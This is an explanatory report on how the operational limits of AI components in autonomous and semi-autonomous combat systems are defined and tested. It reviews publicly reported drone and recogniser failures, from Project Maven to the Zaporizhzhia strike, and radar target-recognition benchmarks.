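# Operational limits of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous combat systems: how they are found, tested, recorded and explained to operators

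## What an operational envelope is, and why learned components make it hard to draw

Every weapon works only under some conditions. An aircraft has a maximum altitude and a howitzer has a maximum range, and crews learn these limits before they use the machine. A system's operational envelope is the set of conditions in which evidence shows that it performs acceptably. US guidance also uses the term "performance envelope".

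Many combat systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. A typical example is software that picks out vehicles in a camera image. Developers take a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, run thousands of example images through it, and adjust the numbers until most of its answers are right. Nobody writes down what a vehicle looks like or the conditions in which the model will fail to recognise one, so someone has to find those conditions by other means.

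### Learned components in combat systems

Target recognition is the most familiar use. A recogniser marks the objects in a camera or other sensor image that it classes as, say, tanks. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, used machine learning to find objects of interest in drone video that analysts had no time to watch in full, according to an April 2026 policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Recognition software has since moved onto the weapons themselves. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, though operators still picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The same article describes the V2U, a Russian loitering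 munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives into its target), which can reportedly go from detection to strike without an operator.

Terminal guidance steers a weapon through its last seconds of flight. A human flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, up to the final dive, but the drone could keep pursuing a selected target if the data link failed.

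Navigation and control systems often use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a long series of choices and receives a score for how well the whole task went. Training produces a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists vehicle navigation, robot motion control, automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the applications of reinforcement learning. A learned pilot is a policy that flies an aircraft, crewed or uncrewed.

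Decision aids, which are further removed from the weapon, sort intelligence and propose targets or courses of action to a commander, lately with the help of language models. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

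Public accounts of all these products need some caution because, as Just Security observes, contractors describe them in whatever terms win contracts. "AI" on a brochure may mean a trained network or image-matching code that a programmer wrote by hand, and anyone who wants to know a product's limits first needs to establish which one it uses.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, whatever software they use. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". If operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is operator-supervised, but it still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual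 targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

A "specific target group" can be one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not any tank of a given model. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

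The word "intend" matters too, because the same hardware can be classified either way depending on its intended use. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement.

An autonomous weapon does not have to use machine learning. The Israeli Harpy drone has attacked radar emitters without an operator's help since the early 1990s, and it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive also expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritise the selected ones and home in on them. A weapon can therefore have as many learned components when a human selects the targets as when it selects them itself. An operator may catch a false cue on a screen, whereas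 an autonomous weapon can attack because of one.

These definitions date from January 2023. They may have changed since, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, as CSIS reports. Other countries use different definitions, and international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

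### Declared domain, demonstrated envelope, concept of employment

A hypothetical armed drone has a daylight camera and a vehicle recogniser. When the recogniser detects a military vehicle, it draws a box on the operator's screen, and the operator decides whether to treat the vehicle as a target. Under the directive, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon whose learned component only cues the operator.

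The developer of the invented recogniser declares that it works by day, without snow, over farmland and roads, from 100 to 400 metres above the ground. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system or component is designed to work. An ODD is a statement of intent, so the developer can write it before the drone has flown.

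A test team flies the invented drone past vehicles 1,200 times. The army that wants to buy it requires the recogniser to cue at least 90% of the vehicles. Between 100 and 300 metres it cues 940 out of 1,000 (94%), and between 300 and 400 metres it cues 142 out of 200 (71%). On this evidence, the operational envelope stops at 300 metres, and a third of the declared altitude range lies outside it.

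The concept of employment is the plan for how, where and by whom a system will be used. For the invented drone, the plan might be that one operator watches one drone over a road that ground troops have reported clear of civilian traffic, and examines a magnified image before acting on any cue. The plan is not a property of the recogniser, but it determines which parts of the envelope the drone will need and how serious an error would be. If a commander gives the same operator four drones, the recogniser performs as before, but the operator may no longer make the careful check that made its mistakes tolerable.

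The three differ in practice because different people are responsible for each. Developers declare domains, testers demonstrate envelopes, and commanders and planners decide on employment. A sales document that quotes the domain as if it were the envelope overstates the invented drone's demonstrated altitude by 100 metres, and only the operator bears the consequences.

An envelope also depends on what counts as acceptable. If the invented army raised its requirement from 90% to 95%, the band below 300 metres would no longer pass as a whole, even though the drone had not changed. Requirements that sound sensible can leave the standard undefined. The Department of Defense guidebook identifies "detects targets as well as humans" as a troublesome requirement because it could refer to the average human or the best one, and to typical performance or the worst. More test flights will not produce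 an envelope until someone decides which standard applies.

### The conventional envelope

In the guidebook's examples of physical systems, an aircraft's envelope consists of an altitude range, a range of cruising speeds and the permissible weather. For an indirect-fire weapon such as a mortar, it might be the minimum and maximum range, the required precision and the rate of fire. Inside those limits, behaviour generally changes smoothly and rather slowly.

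Engineers know where the exceptions are. Physics predicts that the performance of aircraft and shells can change abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound. Research on human behaviour has established that two-way voice links degrade sharply as the end-to-end delay approaches 200 milliseconds, because people start to talk at the same moment and then fall silent at the same moment. A test team that knows about both can put extra test points around them and use fewer elsewhere.

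When performance changes smoothly, a few measurements can cover a whole range of conditions. Suppose that the invented recogniser behaved like a well-understood physical sensor, and that its detection rate could not change by more than one percentage point for every 10 metres of altitude. The test team measures 95% at 200 metres and 91% at 250 metres. At any height *h* in between, the rate must be at least 95 − 0.1(*h* − 200), based on the first measurement, and at least 91 − 0.1(250 − *h*), based on the second. The two lower bounds meet at 245 metres, where the guaranteed rate is at its lowest, 90.5%. Leaving sampling error aside, the team has shown with two measurements that the drone meets its 90% requirement at every height from 200 to 250 metres.

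The whole argument depends on the bound of one point per 10 metres. Without a bound like this, the two measurements are evidence only for 200 and 250 metres.

### Why machine learning breaks the method

For many common kinds of machine learning, there is no known bound on how much a small change in the input can change the output, and the change can be sudden and large. The Department of Defense concludes that the boundaries of acceptable performance may therefore "occur intermittently throughout the parameter space of interest" rather than at its edges. Most of the later difficulties stem from this. In most cases, no physical or empirical theory can predict where the equivalents of Mach 1 and 200 milliseconds will be.

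The invented recogniser's decline above 300 metres is an ordinary edge of the envelope. A vehicle covers fewer pixels from higher up, so any camera engineer would expect it. But suppose that 40 of the 1,000 lower passes took place at around 220 metres over wet asphalt with the sun low, and that the recogniser cued only 16 of those 40 vehicles. That is 40%, at an altitude where the smooth calculation gave at least 90.5%. On the other 960 passes it cued 924, or 96%. The average over all 1,000 passes is still 94%, so it does not reveal this hole. A unit that patrols a wet road each morning would regularly operate in the conditions where the recogniser misses most vehicles.

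Averages are therefore less informative than they would be for a conventional system, and the guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. It also warns against relying on design of experiments, the standard statistical method for spreading a limited number of tests across many conditions. That method assumes that the system's response is continuous between test points and that testers can bound the errors from the variation they observed. It tends to make learned components look more predictable than they are.

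The safer reading of the guidebook's claim is that testers cannot assume there are no holes between their test points in a learned component, although they usually can for a physical system. The claim does not establish that every learned component has many failures. The Department presents the guidebook as the current consensus of people who test such systems, but the claim comes with no count of the holes in any particular recogniser. It is also qualified ("many" techniques, "most" cases) and leaves room for partial remedies, since mathematical methods can sometimes compute a bound on a trained model's worst errors.

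The holes come partly from the training data. Suppose the invented recogniser learned from 40,000 labelled images, nearly all taken in dry summer weather. The mix of conditions in those images, and how often each occurs, is its training distribution. A picture of a truck on a snowy field is then an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. Because the recogniser returns an answer for any grid of pixels, it still returns one for this picture, and may give it a high confidence score. Snow is outside the declared domain, but wet asphalt is inside it, because the developer wrote "by day, over roads" without specifying that the roads in the data were dry. An input can therefore be within the ODD as written and still be unlike the training data.

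Brittleness, a separate problem, is a sharp change in output caused by a small change in input. Suppose the invented drone films a truck on a dry summer road, a scene common in its training data. In one frame the recogniser gives the truck a score of 0.91. In the next, a shadow has moved a few centimetres across the bonnet and the score is 0.22, so the box disappears from the screen. To a person the frames look identical. As the guidebook points out, testers can fly the same route at the same hour past the same truck, but they cannot reproduce the same pixels, so a failure they saw on Tuesday may not recur on Wednesday.

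Project Maven is a real case of mismatched training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that its computer vision component was at first trained on data representative only of the Middle East, and in particular of the US campaign in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and users turned Maven to monitoring refugee movements there, it was of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The account is second-hand, from a podcast interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, and includes no accuracy figures. It still shows that an ordinary change, in this case a different landscape, can make a component much less useful without a software bug or enemy tampering.

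There are also too many combinations of operating conditions to test them all. Operating conditions are the properties of target, sensor and surroundings that affect how well a recogniser works, such as vehicle type, paint, viewing angle, haze and the height of the sun. Ten conditions with five levels each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. The invented team's 1,200 passes could cover at most about one in 8,000 of them. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Pentagon's test office, called the general problem state-space explosion. They argued that random sampling does not solve it, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in real use, even before an adversary starts choosing the difficult ones. They proposed that testers explore a "decision envelope" instead of the familiar physical one.

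### What rule-based systems do differently

Older weapons with autonomous functions, such as the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems, run on explicit if-then code. Such systems can fail terribly, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq, but engineers could trace the logic afterwards and see why a given input had led to a given output. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to legislate on the matter, stresses this contrast with learned components. The Department of Defense agrees on the essentials. It says that, for testers, AI that consists of human-written rules is "just software" and standard software testing applies to it.

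The advocacy paper is imprecise when it describes learned systems as not deterministic. A trained recogniser will usually return the same output for exactly the same pixels, and the paper later warns of adversaries who exploit outputs that are "a reproducible function" of inputs. Engineers with a good recording can therefore often replay a learned component's mistake, but they cannot find the line of code that caused it. Computer vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a single parameter generally has no meaning that a person could check. The usual repair is to add data and retrain, which can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault, so the testers must repeat their tests.

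Rule-based systems can also have envelopes that are hard to draw. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish systems by their complexity. An anti-lock brake compares one easily understood sensor reading with a threshold, so conventional tests are enough. A machine that combines many inputs, models its surroundings and weighs alternative actions cannot be tested exhaustively, whether it is learned or rule-based. Most combat systems contain both kinds of component. If the invented drone misses a truck, the fault may lie in the trained recogniser, in hand-written code that discards small bounding boxes, or in a smear on the lens. A test that records only "missed" cannot distinguish between these causes.

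This places extra demands on test and evaluation, which means measuring what a system does and judging what the measurements mean for its use. Testers have to sample typical conditions and also search for those in which the system performs badly, some of which they will miss. Designers may therefore add runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor finds the main one near a limit. Developers record the known weaknesses in a model card, a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how they tested it and where it is known to fail. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions.

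Operators need a version of the same information that they can use under pressure. Their trust is calibrated when their reliance on a system matches its reliability in the current conditions. An aircraft's speed limit helps with that because it fits on a cockpit placard. The placard for the invented recogniser would have to read "300 metres, but not around 220 over wet asphalt with the sun low", and it still could not list the holes in the envelope that nobody has found yet.

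## How systems have failed in trials and in combat

Reporters have seen several military systems fail, or have obtained documents describing the failures, but the causes are hard to separate. A drone may miss a truck because the surroundings differ from its training data, because that data lacked this kind of target, or because the enemy has adapted to the drone. Its battery may also have overheated, or its radio link may have dropped. Sometimes every part works and the fault lies in integration, the way the parts, the network and the crew work together. Journalists often describe all of these as failures of AI, although a learned component causes only some of them.

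### Unfamiliar views, weather and targets

The clearest public case of a learned component at fault is an experimental target recogniser described by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, in remarks that the trade publication Defense One reported in December 2021. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that its answers were right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%.

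An operator who believed that confidence figure would expect about 10 mistakes in every 100 answers and get about 75. If the confidence scores had dropped along with accuracy, the software could have marked its answers as doubtful, and the drop in accuracy would have done less harm. But the scores came from the same training as the answers, and that training included no overhead views that could have lowered the scores.

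The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at the same time, so nobody can tell from Simpson's account how much each change contributed, though people who retell the case usually blame the angle. Simpson also gave the 25% figure loosely, in a talk, without a test report that others could check.

In February 2024, Bloomberg reported accuracy figures for Project Maven, which soldiers were already using. In the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, humans correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60% of the time. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%. A shortage of snowy training images would explain such a fall, but snow also makes tanks harder for people to see. Without human scores on the same snowy images, it is unclear how much of the fall is specific to the software. The percentages also leave out false alarms. A recogniser that finds 60% of the tanks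 is much more useful if it rarely marks a rock as a tank than if it marks one rock for every tank.

These numbers are too old to show how accurate Maven is in 2026. More recent coverage has dealt with speed. In October 2026 The Wall Street Journal credited AI tools with speeding up intelligence analysis and target selection in US operations, according to Sky News Arabia's summary, *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*. The summary gives no accuracy figures.

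There are few public examples of a recogniser failing on a new type of vehicle, but this is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. If the invented recogniser misses a truck with an unfamiliar body shape, no box appears on the screen, so the operator has no reason to think a truck was there. Testers in a trial would notice the miss because they know where they parked the trucks, but in combat probably nobody would notice it.

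### Jamming and terminal guidance

An enemy can also attack a drone's radio link or its satellite navigation. Jamming covers the signal with noise, and spoofing substitutes a false one. Drone makers have responded with software that can navigate or home in on a target without either signal, so a drone's performance under jamming now depends on that software as well as its radios.

In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, spent four days in Alaska testing two long-range attack drones under jamming. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) describes two of the runs. The Red Dragon, made by AV, repeatedly failed to find its target and then crashed into a hill. Its navigation does not depend on GPS, so losing GPS alone should not have made it fail. Dragoon's Sender flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. By the end of the trial,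 both drones were coming closer to their targets.

Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, would not name a cause. He said that jamming and software bugs interact in complicated ways and that his team had to analyse the data first. A learned component, an ordinary programming error, or both may have been at fault. An outsider can conclude only that neither drone had yet been shown to work under that jamming.

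Anduril's reconnaissance drone, the Ghost, struggled with Russian jamming and the terrain in Ukraine, according to The Defense Post. The company released a revised model, the Ghost X, in late 2023 to fix these problems. In January 2025, a Ghost X fell out of control during US Army training near Hohenfels, Germany, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril blamed a rotor. If that is right, the crash does not show whether the Ghost X handles jamming better than the original.

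In Ukraine, terminal guidance has become a common way to counter jamming, because tracking software can stay on the operator's chosen target after the link drops. In a March 2025 paper for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that 10 to 20% of drones hit their targets without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% did with it. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and the gain depends heavily on how much jamming there is.

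An invented example shows why. A unit launches 100 drones under heavy jamming. Ten break down on the way, 60 lose the video link near the target and miss, and 20 of the remaining 30 hit, so the hit rate is 20%. With tracking software, 45 of the 60 that lose the link also hit, raising the rate to 65%. On a quiet stretch of the front, 10 of 100 drones again break down, but none loses its link. The other 90 arrive under manual control and 60 of them hit, a rate of 60%. If the software steered all 90 and three in four hit, as under jamming, the rate would be about 68%. The same software therefore adds 45 percentage points to the hit rate under jamming and about eight on the quiet stretch.

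The tracker also has limits, most of which come from the camera. A target is harder to follow in dust or darkness, when it contrasts poorly with its background, or when it drives behind a building after the operator has selected it. Hit rates for each of these conditions would be far more useful than a single range, but armies have good reasons to keep them secret. Reuters' *Defense Firm Anduril Faces Setbacks From Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on Anduril's drones, citing state-secrecy laws.

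### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

A person still chooses the target with this kind of terminal guidance, but Ukrainian investigators concluded that software made the final choice in a Russian strike on 6 July 2026. The small drone used in the strike killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The New York Times published the investigators' findings on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence.

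The drone was a Molniya, a cheap winged model, and it flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run vision models. Because the Russians had not encrypted the module, Ukrainian experts could read its files. They found terrain images, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that they said showed the kinds of target it could recognise. In their reconstruction, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and once it is nearby the software picks out an object such as a propane tank.

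The missing antennas prove little on their own, because a drone without a link could be following a pre-programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is better evidence, but the public knows about it only from specialists whose country is at war with the drone's makers. Reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* makes a comparable case about the V2U, based on missing communications parts, the onboard computer and behaviour in flight. In both cases the different kinds of evidence support one another, but outsiders have not been able to check them.

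Bondar said that, if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a targeting system. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) omit that condition from their headlines.

Even if software chose the target, it may not have malfunctioned. According to Rzeczpospolita, the drone dropped towards the petrol station, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. The recogniser may have found the kind of tank its developers had trained it to find, in which case the drone failed to steer past the wall. It may also have locked on to something else. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, thinks the developers trained the software in virtual reality. Simulated scenes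 might have prepared it badly for an approach between real buildings, but that is speculation.

The deaths could have happened without any recognition error. Local officials told reporters that Russia was aiming such drones at petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as at military sites. A recogniser that found propane tanks with perfect accuracy would still have endangered everyone at the station. A system that works within its operational limits does its assigned task reliably, but here that task put civilians in danger.

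In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing systems that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza notes that no deaths from attacks by these systems have become public.

### Heat, batteries and lost links

The US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6, a mock war at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, from 20 to 29 July 2026. The Wall Street Journal's October article on the exercise described an Anduril drone that had to land because it overheated and others that lost contact with their operators behind mountains. Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, a summary of that article, also lists strong winds, overheated servers, and batteries that ran down and would not recharge.

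DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) is by a reporter who spent four days at the exercise. The overheating drone was the Bolt-M, a small armed quadcopter. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew it, said it was more likely to overheat the longer it flew, so he had to keep it moving while he searched for targets. Anduril had given the soldiers a "cheat sheet" for overheating, and a spokesperson acknowledged the problem and promised changes to procedures, software and hardware. Another drone at the exercise, the Perimeter 8, had water cooling and worked day and night.

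Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half of its advertised range of more than 12 miles. The soldiers shared the airspace with the rest of their division and had only short windows in which to fly, so they chose to make more flights over shorter distances. Terrain and radio conditions also limited them. The scouts had trained on the flat plains of Colorado, which did not match the desert, where ridges blocked their links. When the mock enemy jammed the video, the soldiers had to change how they flew.

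Very little of this bears on target recognition. Anduril designed the Bolt-M so that a human takes part in every AI-enabled decision, and the soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets by looking at the video. Some drones could track a target automatically or fly home after losing their link. Sky News Arabia's summary likewise reports that soldiers flew for limited periods without making full use of the drones' autonomy or AI tools. The flights at Fort Irwin are therefore poor evidence of whether recognisers work in the desert.

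In the exercise's best-known remedy, soldiers used wet T-shirts to cool some of the Army's Starlink ground terminals, which had overheated and were passing less data. According to Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, concluded that the Army may not always need to buy hardened equipment. Wet cloth is a sensible way to keep a device with an ordinary temperature limit working in hotter conditions, provided that a soldier has water to spare and time to keep the cloth wet.

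Heat can also cause failures that look like recognition errors. Many processors slow down when they get hot. If the computer on the invented drone slowed from 20 images a second to four, a truck that stayed in view for two seconds would appear in eight processed images instead of 40. The recogniser would miss more trucks because of the slowdown, and retraining it on pictures of deserts would not fix that.

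Even the temperature at Fort Irwin is uncertain. The Wall Street Journal reported about 43 °C, while *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (Hürriyet Daily News) cites a peak of 50.5 °C from The Telegraph. Both could be correct for different hours or places, but deriving a heat limit would require a reading taken beside the drone when it failed.

The Navy has had trouble with communication links as well. David Jeans reported for Reuters, in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, that a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California and stopped operations for almost an hour. According to a Navy safety report quoted in NDTV's copy of the story, Starlink had also struggled during tests in April 2025 with the amount of data needed to control many vehicles at once. A trial with one boat would not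 have exposed this limit, because it depended on how many were connected. The Navy also found fault with radios and a network system from two other suppliers.

### When the parts do not work together

Anduril told DefenseScoop that the Bolt-M was connected to the Army's prototype command network at Fort Irwin. None of the soldiers the reporter interviewed there said their drones were on it, and some did not know whether they were. The connection may have existed without anyone telling the crews, but a drone cannot help a commander through the network if its operator does not know how to use it.

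Much of the trouble with new equipment in the exercise was of this kind. Sky News Arabia reports that one crew needed another ten minutes to launch a Theiss UAV Solutions drone after waiting for its battery to charge, whereas Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of similar size in under a minute. A soldier who flew Teledyne's Rogue 1 described a 30-second delay. Teledyne's spokesperson called the complaint "suspect" and said the operators had received very little training. The division had kept vendors out of the training area to see how soldiers managed alone. That made the exercise more realistic but made it harder for the companies to separate operator error from malfunction.

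In a Navy incident in May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software, stopped automatically because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Stopping may have been the safest thing for the boats to do at that point. The original fault could have been in the commands, the software or the connection between them, so blaming Anduril's AI would be a guess.

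In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius, Anduril's winged drone, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone plunged 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test in the state soon afterwards. Reuters learned of both crashes from an Air Force test summary, but did not establish whether a wing, motor, sensor or software failed.

Anduril called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many of the flights had ended in failure, so the failure rate cannot be calculated. The company also argued that failures are a natural and intentional part of testing. That is reasonable, since a test team that sees no failures has probably not tested the system to its limits, but it does not support the company's claim that the Altius is ready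 for battle. The Pentagon announced a further purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million on the day of the Air Force demonstration, but the contract does not show that the drones are ready either.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Main cause, as far as it is public | Learned component at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force recogniser, described in 2021 | Surroundings and unfamiliar targets | Yes |
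| Project Maven in snow, 2024 figures | Surroundings | Probably, at least in part |
| Ghost in Ukraine | Enemy jamming, terrain | Unknown |
| Ghost X in Germany, January 2025 | Hardware (a rotor, according to Anduril) | No |
| Navy boats and Starlink, April and August 2025 | Communications | No |
| Navy boats with Lattice, May 2025 | Probably integration | Unknown |
| Attack drones in Alaska, June 2025 | Enemy jamming (simulated), possibly software | Unknown |
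| Altius in Florida, November 2025 | Not public | Unknown |
| Fort Irwin, July 2026 | Heat, batteries, links, integration | No sign of it, and soldiers made little use of AI |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

A learned component was clearly or probably at fault in only two of the ten cases, and both accounts date from before 2025. Half of the entries are "unknown". For the most recent systems, the public evidence is considerably better on heat and radio links than on recognition.

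### Why the record is skewed

Public lists of incidents will underrepresent recognition errors relative to mechanical failures, because recognition errors are harder to see. A crashed drone leaves wreckage and often a written record, whereas a recogniser's failure to detect a truck goes unnoticed unless someone already knew the truck was there.

Journalists then add the opposite bias by attributing mechanical failures to AI. Minval Politika writes that American AI systems could not fight at Fort Irwin, and cites overheated servers and flat batteries as evidence. Successes at the same exercise attracted less attention. Hürriyet Daily News reports that a Shadow drone kept its link while the mock enemy tried to disrupt it. Sky News Arabia reports that officers credited data-sharing tools with cutting the time needed to plan and communicate missions by two-thirds. That figure is the Army's own,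 and the method behind it is unpublished.

Secrecy can hide successes as well as failures. In Alaska, reporters watched the two American drones miss. Two Ukrainian companies were competing in the same project, and one had already met its test requirements in Ukraine, but the Defense Innovation Unit withheld that company's name for security reasons. Anyone judging the project only by what reporters saw would underrate it. A military that classifies its test results can also hide a serious weakness from the public for years, and often should, because an enemy could exploit it.

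Vendors publish the results that help them sell. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has said that Altius drones destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets, without giving the number of launches or misses. People who give reporters unflattering material may also have motives, and the sources for the Reuters story included former employees. Officials have interests too. Emeneker was looking for a military service to buy the drones from his Alaska trial, so his admission that they had disappointed him carries more weight than praise would have.

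The Army's test command may eventually answer some of the questions about Fort Irwin. Its evaluators collected soldiers' complaints about the command network and compared them with digital logs from the systems, a comparison that would help distinguish a slow network from a faulty program. In August 2026 the command told DefenseScoop that it was still working on the results. Even good logs will have limited use unless they include the conditions of every attempt, including successful ones.

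## Describing the conditions a system is meant for

Before testers can look for a system's limits, someone has to write down the conditions in which it should work. This is fairly easy for heat or battery charge, which caused so much trouble at Fort Irwin, because each is a single number that a cheap sensor can measure. The conditions for a recogniser are harder to describe, because almost anything in the picture may affect its answer and its developers cannot be sure which details it relies on.

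### Operating conditions in radar recognition

Military engineers met this problem decades ago in automatic target recognition, the use of software to find and classify targets in sensor data. Much of the public research uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and in any weather. In the 1990s the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced a set of these images called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Its most widely used public subset shows ten types of military vehicle, and researchers still test new methods on it.

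The field still groups operating conditions as MSTAR did, into target, sensor and surroundings. Target conditions include the vehicle's type and version and the direction it faces. Sensor conditions include the radar's frequency and its depression angle (how steeply it points down). The surroundings include the ground, trees and buildings.

Under MSTAR's standard operating condition, the training images are taken at a depression angle of 17° and the test images at 15°, so the test shows the same vehicles from almost the same angle. Extended operating conditions differ more from the training data. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) lists tests at 30° and 45°, on other versions of a vehicle, and with added noise. Because "standard" is defined relative to the training data, a 30° view counts as extended even if a radar in service often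 operates at that angle.

Recognisers now score about 99% under the standard condition, but they could get much of that score from the ground around the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is possible because the training and test images share the same ground, a flaw researchers have warned about since 2004.

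MSTAR included surroundings among its headings, but the public images show flat grassland, so their users could not see what effect a change of surroundings would have. A condition that never varies in the data is easy to leave out of a description because the test results never show its effect.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a more varied benchmark. A drone carried a radar past 40 types of civilian vehicle, at four depression angles and in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Shaya trained a network on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8% of the vehicles correctly in other images from those two scenes and 22.8% in images from the remaining three, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

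The 96.8% may be inflated, because two images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and if one is in the training data, the other is an easy test. But that is unlikely to explain a gap of 74 percentage points.

Shaya then repeated the training and the test with only a square around each vehicle visible, and accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. Reliance on the familiar background had therefore caused some of the errors, but removing it raised accuracy by only eight percentage points. Some of the remaining loss may come from buildings and trees, which can hide a vehicle from the radar or add echoes that overlap with the vehicle's own.

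Accuracy also fell as the depression angle moved further from those used in training. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. These results cover only civilian vehicles and one collection of radar images, and armed forces may hold secret image libraries with far better coverage, so the results do not show how accurate a fielded weapon is. They do show that a headline accuracy score means little without the training and test conditions.

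### The operational design domain

Makers of automated cars needed a similar description to tell regulators and drivers where a car could safely drive itself. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day in a car's operational design domain. For example, a carmaker might limit automated driving to motorways in daylight at speeds below 60 km/h. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing these domains, groups the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic.

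Radar engineers list the target first when they describe operating conditions, but ISO 34503, the standard for describing where automated vehicles can operate, has no heading for targets. An automated car can usually avoid a truck without knowing whose it is, but a weapon's recognition system has to tell a military truck from a farmer's. The description of its operating domain must therefore specify which vehicles it can tell apart.

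*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted a similar definition but extended it to any AI-based system and to each AI constituent, meaning the learned part inside a larger system. A drone's airframe and its recogniser can therefore have separate domains, which is useful because the airframe may cope with a snowstorm that leaves the recogniser useless.

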